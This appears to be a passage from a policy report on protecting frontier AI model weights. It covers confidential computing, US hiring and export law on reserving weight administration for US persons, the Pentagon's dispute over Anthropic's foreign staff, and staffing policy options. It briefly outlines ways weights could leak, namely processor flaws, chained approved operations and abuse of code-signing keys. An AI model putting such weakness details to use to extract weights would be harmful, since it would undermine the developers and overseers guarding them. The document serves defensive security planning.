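A developer would have fewer people and agents to worry about if its machines could use the weights without revealing them to an administrator. Confidential computing aims to do this with a protected area inside a chip. In a step called attestation, the chip proves to a key server which software it is running. If that software is on the approved list, the server releases the key to the weights, and the chip decrypts them and runs the model inside the protected area. An administrator who controls the rest of the machine sees only encrypted data.

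RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, although in 2024 it was not yet ready for production on AI chips. RAND also specified that the protected area must resist physical attack, that the key to the weights must never leave it, and that it may run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers.

Current AI chips do not meet all of these conditions. According to the task force's June revision, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the machine's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. Commercial chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. An attacker might also get data out by combining several approved operations that are each harmless alone. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does not require trust in the main processor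 and checks the order of operations. Chip makers need years to build such features into a product, and the task force lists as an open question whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

Confidential computing would help with some jobs in the hypothetical team more than others. It can already make it much harder for a cluster administrator, or a cloud provider's remote staff, to read weights from memory. A developer could then worry less about these people's nationality, for the same reason that a foreign operator may maintain a disk of encrypted missile drawings. It does not yet protect as well against a data-centre technician who can attach equipment to the machine. Any of these people could still switch the machine off. Interpretability researchers would gain little, because they need to read the data that the chip is designed to hide.

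The technology also gives more power to whoever approves the software. If the chip runs anything with a valid signature, someone who can sign a program that prints the weights can steal them without logging in to a storage server. The people who hold the signing keys and maintain the list of approved software would then be the most important weight administrators in the company. A developer that screened only its storage and cluster teams would miss them.

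## Could a US developer lawfully and sensibly reserve weight administration for US persons?

A US developer acting alone can probably reserve weight administration for US persons, but generally not for US citizens only. AWS applies that stricter rule in GovCloud. Federal hiring law protects most green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum from a citizens-only rule, unless a law or a government contract requires one. Engineers on temporary visas have less protection.

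It is harder to say whether a US-person rule is sensible, because the rule would exclude many engineers who are not vulnerable to pressure from a hostile state and admit some who are.

### Whom the hiring law protects

The main statute, the U.S. Code's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality § 1324b* (2020), bars an employer with more than three staff from refusing to hire or dismissing a "protected individual" because of citizenship status. Citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most green-card holders are protected individuals.

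Some green-card holders are US persons under ITAR but are not protected from citizenship discrimination in hiring. They lose that protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, whereas ITAR sets no such deadline for remaining a US person. An engineer who has held a green card for 15 years and never applied is therefore a US person, but an employer may reject her for not being a citizen. The employer still may not reject her because of her national origin.

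An engineer on a temporary work visa is not a protected individual under section 1324b, so the statute does not stop a developer from rejecting him over his immigration status. A US-person rule therefore fits the statute much better than a citizens-only rule.

A non-citizen excluded from the job may have a claim under section 1981 of Title 42, a civil-rights statute that some federal courts read as barring private employers from discriminating against non-citizens. State law may add more protection. A developer would want legal advice on both before advertising a job for US persons only.

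The statute also lets an employer prefer a citizen to a non-citizen if the two are equally qualified. This preference applies to a choice between two actual candidates, so it can't justify refusing to consider green-card holders at all.

The law is less clear about what an employer may do after hiring. The ban covers hiring, firing and recruitment for a fee, but does not mention which team an employee joins. A developer might therefore hire a green-card holder as an engineer and then keep her out of the weight enclaves. This is not a safe way around the rule, because a judge who finds a violation can order an employer to lift restrictions on someone's assignments. And if the job consists of administering weights, keeping her out is effectively the same as refusing to hire her for it.

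The fines are small for a frontier developer. The 2020 text sets them at $250 to $2,000 per person for a first order and up to $10,000 for repeated violations, before adjustment for inflation. Fines of $2,000 for each of fifty rejected applicants would total $100,000. The judge can also order the company to hire the applicants and give them back pay. An applicant can take a claim of deliberate discrimination to a judge herself if the official who handles these complaints has not acted on it within 120 days.

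### Why a defence contract changes the answer

Section 1324b makes an exception for citizenship requirements that an employer must impose to comply with a law, regulation or executive order, or that a government contract imposes. The exception also covers requirements that the Attorney General determines are essential for doing business with a government agency.

Suppose an engineer from India who recently got her green card applies for three storage jobs. The first is in a classified region at IL6, where the Defense Department requires citizens, so the provider can lawfully turn her down. The second is in a government region at IL4, where the department's guide accepts US persons, including green card holders. The third is at an AI developer with no government contract, where she would have access to weights that may be worth more to a foreign intelligence service than anything in the IL4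 region. But no government requirement limits that job to citizens, so the developer can't lawfully reject her for lacking citizenship.

The exception covers what the government requires, not what a provider finds convenient, so it may not cover everything that cloud providers do. AWS wants citizens for GovCloud, which holds IL4 and IL5 data. If it rejected this engineer for a GovCloud job, it would need some other requirement that made citizenship necessary. It may well have one in a contract, and the Tier 3 investigations that the Defense Department began to require in June 2026 could be difficult for a non-citizen to get. AWS can also move its current citizen employees into the region, which the statute restricts less clearly than hiring.

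A developer with a defence contract gets the same limited help. If the contract says that only citizens may handle the military's copy of a model, the developer can restrict that work to citizens. The contract would not obviously justify the same rule for the team that looks after the developer's commercial models.

### The exporters' mistake

ITAR and the EAR restrict who may receive controlled items without a licence, but they contain no hiring requirements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024). Defence manufacturers have often assumed otherwise. The Justice Department tells employers not to limit a job to citizens on the grounds that it involves export-controlled items, since any US person, citizen or not, may receive them.

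The Justice Department first issued this guidance on 18 April 2023, together with an enforcement action against General Motors, according to Hogan Lovells' *US export controls compliance while avoiding immigration-related discrimination*. General Motors settled for $365,000, Reed Smith reported. The company had mixed its export checks with Form I-9, which every US employer uses to confirm a new employee's permission to work, and had required green-card holders to show a foreign passport as a condition of employment. The settlement required it to stop both practices and train its staff, according to the National Law Review.

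A developer that checks for US-person status could easily make the same mistake. For Form I-9, a new cluster administrator may choose which documents to show from an official list. A driving licence and a Social Security card are enough, but neither proves that she is a US person. If the developer insists on a green card or passport for the I-9, it may break the law even if its US-person rule is lawful. The Justice Department advises employers to make the export check separately, only for jobs that need it, and to tell the employee why they are asking. Employers should also store copies of documents from the export check apart from the I-9 records.

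The Justice Department has kept investigating exporters that misread their obligations, as Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under US Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024) noted. How strictly it enforces these rules depends partly on who runs it. In August 2023 it sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had used export law as a reason to reject refugees and people with asylum. The department dropped the case in February 2025.

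The statute also protects US citizens. Facebook agreed to a $14 million settlement with the Justice and Labor Departments over its hiring of visa holders and sponsorship of green cards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch* (2022). The government had accused it of reserving jobs for visa holders and passing over American applicants. A developer that reserves a job for one irreplaceable foreign researcher therefore also takes on some legal risk.

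The Justice Department's advice is broader than the protection in the statute. The department generally tells employers not to limit hiring by "citizenship status or immigration status" unless a law or contract requires it, and it does not explain that visa holders fall outside the statute's ban on citizenship-status discrimination. A developer with a US-person rule would be relying on the statute's wording and going against the department's general advice.

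### Export control of model weights

A cloud provider can cite ITAR as a reason to reserve administration for US persons, because ITAR covers some of the data its customers store, such as missile drawings. ITAR probably doesn't cover the weights of a general-purpose chatbot, which aren't technical data about a military item. It might cover the weights of a model that the developer had trained for weapons design.

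In January 2025, the Commerce Department tried to control some model weights under the EAR. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule mainly about AI chip exports, also added entry 4E091 to the department's control list. The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Only the largest models of the time came near that threshold.

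Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it. It also promised a replacement, so a developer has to check whether any later rule covers its weights. Unlisted weights fall into the EAR's residual category, which usually requires a licence only for embargoed countries, sanctioned parties and certain prohibited uses.

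A listing could greatly affect staffing because of the deemed-export rule. If a Canadian engineer on a visa could read controlled weights in San Francisco, her employer might be exporting them to Canada. The employer would then need a licence for her or have to block her access. The effect would depend heavily on the details of the control, since the Commerce Department has excluded deemed exports from some of its advanced-chip controls. No developer had to run a workforce under the 2025 rule, so there is no experience to learn from.

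If the Commerce Department listed weights again and did not exempt deemed exports, a developer would have a much better reason to prefer US persons, though still no reason to prefer citizens over other US persons. The developer could also apply for licences for a few foreign specialists, or use confidential computing so that foreign administrators never handled readable weights.

### Section 1513 and AI suppliers

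Congress can also set staffing rules through the Defense Department's contracts for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorisation act as ordering the development of physical and cybersecurity procurement requirements for the department's AI systems. The description mentions no citizenship or nationality test for suppliers' staff.

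Security requirements under section 1513 could still come to include a personnel rule, because physical and computer security both depend on who may enter a building or log in. The Defense Department could require weight administrators to pass background checks or be US persons, or require a second person to take part whenever weights are copied. It is unclear whether the department has written any workforce terms under the section.

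If the government writes citizenship requirements into its contracts, they would change the legal position as well as the security rules. A developer whose contract required it to staff a team with US citizens could use the exception in section 1324b. At present, a developer that adopted the same rule on its own initiative would be taking a legal risk.

The act's other AI provisions are less useful for this purpose. Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to produce guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by hostile states. This guidance can help a developer choose sensible controls, but it is voluntary, so it would probably not count as a legal requirement. Section 1532 bars the Defense Department from using AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including DeepSeek's. It excludes suppliers by country but does not restrict whom an American supplier may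 employ. The stricter rule in section 1692, which covers people connected with the same four countries, applies to the department's cloud systems.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic's foreign staff

In March 2026, three months after the act became law, the Pentagon said in a court declaration that Anthropic's foreign employees, including Chinese nationals, were a security risk. It said that other AI developers had safeguards that reduced the risk from their own foreign staff. The Pentagon was presumably worried that Beijing could use China's National Intelligence Law to order Chinese nationals to help it.

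The Pentagon did not argue that AI developers should employ only US persons. If good safeguards can make foreign staff acceptable at one company, the useful comparison is between the companies' safeguards. No such comparison is public.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied for the company. He pointed to the US government's security-clearance vetting of Anthropic personnel, according to the news site AIChief. He added that, to his knowledge, no other AI company had used cleared staff to develop the models it supplied for classified work.

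His second point is stronger. The government ordinarily gives clearances only to citizens, so we can't learn much about Chinese nationals on visas from clearance vetting. But if cleared staff built Claude Gov, fewer foreign employees had a chance to tamper with it. It would help to know how much of Claude Gov comes from code and training shared across all the company's models, since uncleared staff could have worked on those.

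The Pentagon's own record also weakens its argument. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the 18-month vetting, of a kind that normally covers foreign influence, had ended in a Top Secret clearance for Anthropic as a company. In June 2025 the government authorised Claude for FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 work, and a month later the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The court found that before 2 March 2026 the Pentagon had identified no supply-chain risk from the company. The Pentagon was also auditing Anthropic's existing technology for malicious intrusions, and did not claim to have found any.

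The foreign-staff argument seems to have mattered little in the California case. Under Secretary Emil Michael's original memo, which the court quoted at length, gave several reasons why the risk had grown: Anthropic's contract terms, its demand for a say in operations, its dealings with the press and its questions about one military operation. None concerned nationality. By August, according to the judge, "trust" was the only factor unique to Anthropic that the government still relied on.

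Critics outside the company mostly attacked the designation as punishment for Anthropic's opinions. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists supporting briefs from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Axios reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice on Anthropic's part and called the designation a "spectacular overreach". She later dissented from the appeals court's ruling.

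Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing some national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In that scenario the company's leaders give the order, so replacing every foreign employee with an American would not prevent this.

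The Pentagon can continue to remove Claude while Anthropic seeks a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant one, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. That is a small sample, and a rehearing might not address the argument about foreign staff.

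Anthropic could not easily have removed the Pentagon's objection by dismissing its Chinese employees. Some of them may hold green cards, and section 1324b covers firing as well as hiring. Unless a contract or regulation required the dismissals, they might have satisfied the Pentagon but exposed the company to a discrimination case from the Justice Department.

### How many AI staff are not US persons?

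No frontier developer seems to publish how many of its employees are US persons. Lisa Thiergart estimated that a very high proportion of technical staff are not US citizens, but she gave no number, and that group includes green-card holders, whom a US-person rule would admit.

The best-known figures record where researchers took their first degrees, not whether they are US persons. MacroPolo, a think tank, examined researchers whose papers appeared at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth or so of researchers who worked at American institutions, about 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. This is good evidence that American AI depends on people who grew up abroad. But someone who graduated in Beijing in 2005 may have been a US citizen for years, and an American can take a degree abroad. The figures also include many researchers who worked at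 universities.

The hypothetical workforce below, with 1,000 technical staff, shows how much the possible measures can differ. The adversary countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

| Group | People | US persons only | Citizens only | No adversary-country nationals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens born in the United States | 450 | Admits | Admits | Admits |
| Naturalised citizens | 150 | Admits | Admits | Admits |
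| Green-card holders from adversary countries | 40 | Admits | Excludes | Excludes |
| Other green-card holders | 110 | Admits | Excludes | Admits |
| Visa holders from adversary countries | 80 | Excludes | Excludes | Excludes |
| Other visa holders | 170 | Excludes | Excludes | Admits |
| **Staff who remain** | **1,000** | **750** | **600** | **880** |

In this company 55% of the staff are foreign-born, 40% are not US citizens, 25% are not US persons and 12% are adversary-country nationals. A newspaper could report any of these as the company's "foreign" share. A US-person rule would exclude the 25% who are not US persons, so an estimate based on the foreign-born share would be more than twice the correct figure.

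The real proportions also depend on how long engineers wait for green cards. The law limits how many employment-based green cards can go to people born in any one country each year, so engineers born in India and China often wait much longer than those born in Canada. An Indian engineer may still be a foreign person after ten years in Texas, while a Canadian who arrived three years ago may already be a US person. A US-person rule therefore partly selects people by the length of the wait for their country of birth.

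### Admitting only US persons

The best argument for a US-person rule is its simplicity. A developer can check a passport or green card in minutes, an auditor can verify the result, and nobody has to judge an employee's loyalty. The rule also matches the distinction already used in export law, so the developer would need fewer changes if the Commerce Department put weights back on its export control list.

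The rule may be a small burden for a small operations team. The hypothetical team of 53 administrators would be about 7% of the invented company's 750 US persons. But the company could still have too few US persons in one speciality. For example, if it has 12 key management experts, five of them on visas, and needs 11 to staff two seats around the clock, it has to hire four more US persons or accept gaps at night.

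Excluding researchers would be much more disruptive. If 200 of them need direct access to the weights and a quarter are on visas, the rule would keep out 50. Some of those 50 may be the only people who understand part of the training system. A developer could give them access through restricted tools, but those tools are poorly suited to interpretability work.

The rule is also poorly targeted. To exclude the 80 visa holders from adversary countries, the company also excludes 170 people from other countries. It still admits the 40 green-card holders from adversary countries, along with naturalised citizens whose families live there.

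### Excluding adversary-country nationals

This policy fits the coercion argument more closely. It keeps out all 120 adversary-country nationals and leaves the company with 130 more people than the US-person rule does. The Indian engineer in Texas and colleagues from Canada, Britain and France can stay, which is a large advantage for a developer that relies on foreign researchers.

A ban on Chinese citizens would be better aimed than a US-person rule, but it is also more likely to break the law. It would exclude Chinese citizens who recently received green cards, whom section 1324b protects, while a US-person rule mainly excludes people the section doesn't cover. The ban also looks much more like national-origin discrimination, which Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids.

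In *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973), the Supreme Court held that Title VII does not itself forbid an employer to require US citizenship, but does forbid a citizenship test whose purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. A rule that singles out Chinese citizens would be far harder to defend on that basis than one that treats all foreigners alike. Mondaq's *Guide to Complying with US Export Control and Immigration and Anti-Discrimination Laws* takes a broader view of Title VII, treating national-origin discrimination as typically including discrimination by citizenship or immigration status.

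Title VII has a national-security exception, but only for jobs on which a statute or executive order imposes a security requirement. Here too, the government can make lawful a restriction that a developer would struggle to justify alone. If officials believe that adversary-country nationals should not administer frontier weights, they could impose that rule themselves and take responsibility for it.

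The policy could also do harm inside the company. Chinese-born researchers who expect their employer to distrust them may leave for a competitor or return to China, taking what they know about training models with them. Employees might become less willing to report threats against their relatives abroad if doing so could cost them their jobs.

### Vetting each person by role

Under the third policy, the developer vets each candidate according to the access the job gives. The SL5 task force's sensitivity levels are the most detailed version of this policy. Nationality may affect what an investigator looks into, but it doesn't decide the result.

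Individual vetting can find problems that both nationality rules miss. A US-born citizen with large gambling debts passes any citizenship test, and so does a naturalised citizen whose brother works for a Chinese ministry. An investigator has some chance of discovering the debts or the brother's job. Vetting also lets the developer keep its foreign specialists and limit the most intrusive questions to the few people who can copy weights.

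Vetting 53 administrators would cost $2.65 million even at $50,000 a person, so money would not be a serious obstacle. The larger problem is that the checks may not be good enough, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question even for their own design. A private company can't search intelligence files for a candidate's name, and an applicant prepared by an intelligence service will have good answers ready.

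Vetting can also turn into a nationality rule without anyone intending it. If every candidate with parents in China fails, the developer has excluded most Chinese nationals and many Chinese Americans, and it has the same legal problem as before. To avoid this, it would need to write standards about conduct and pressure, such as recent contact with a foreign official or a debt the person can't explain, apply them to everyone, and let people challenge a refusal.

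### Choosing by job

A developer can set different policies for different roles. For storage administrators and key holders, a US-person rule combined with individual vetting looks reasonable because the group is small, the jobs resemble cloud operations, and qualified US persons are available. The rule adds modest protection with modest drawbacks, and the vetting addresses some of the risks the rule misses.

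A nationality rule has much greater drawbacks when applied to researchers, so it is better to vet them individually and set technical limits on what each person can take out. Under either arrangement, the developer can require everyone to work in the United States. That requirement addresses the risk of Chinese police arresting an engineer, and it is much easier to defend in court than a rule based on where people were born.

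Of the nationality rules, a ban on adversary-country nationals is the best targeted, but it makes the least sense for a developer to adopt alone. It might make sense as a government requirement for a few of the most sensitive posts, because officials could see the intelligence that supports it, grant exceptions, and defend the rule if a rejected engineer sued.
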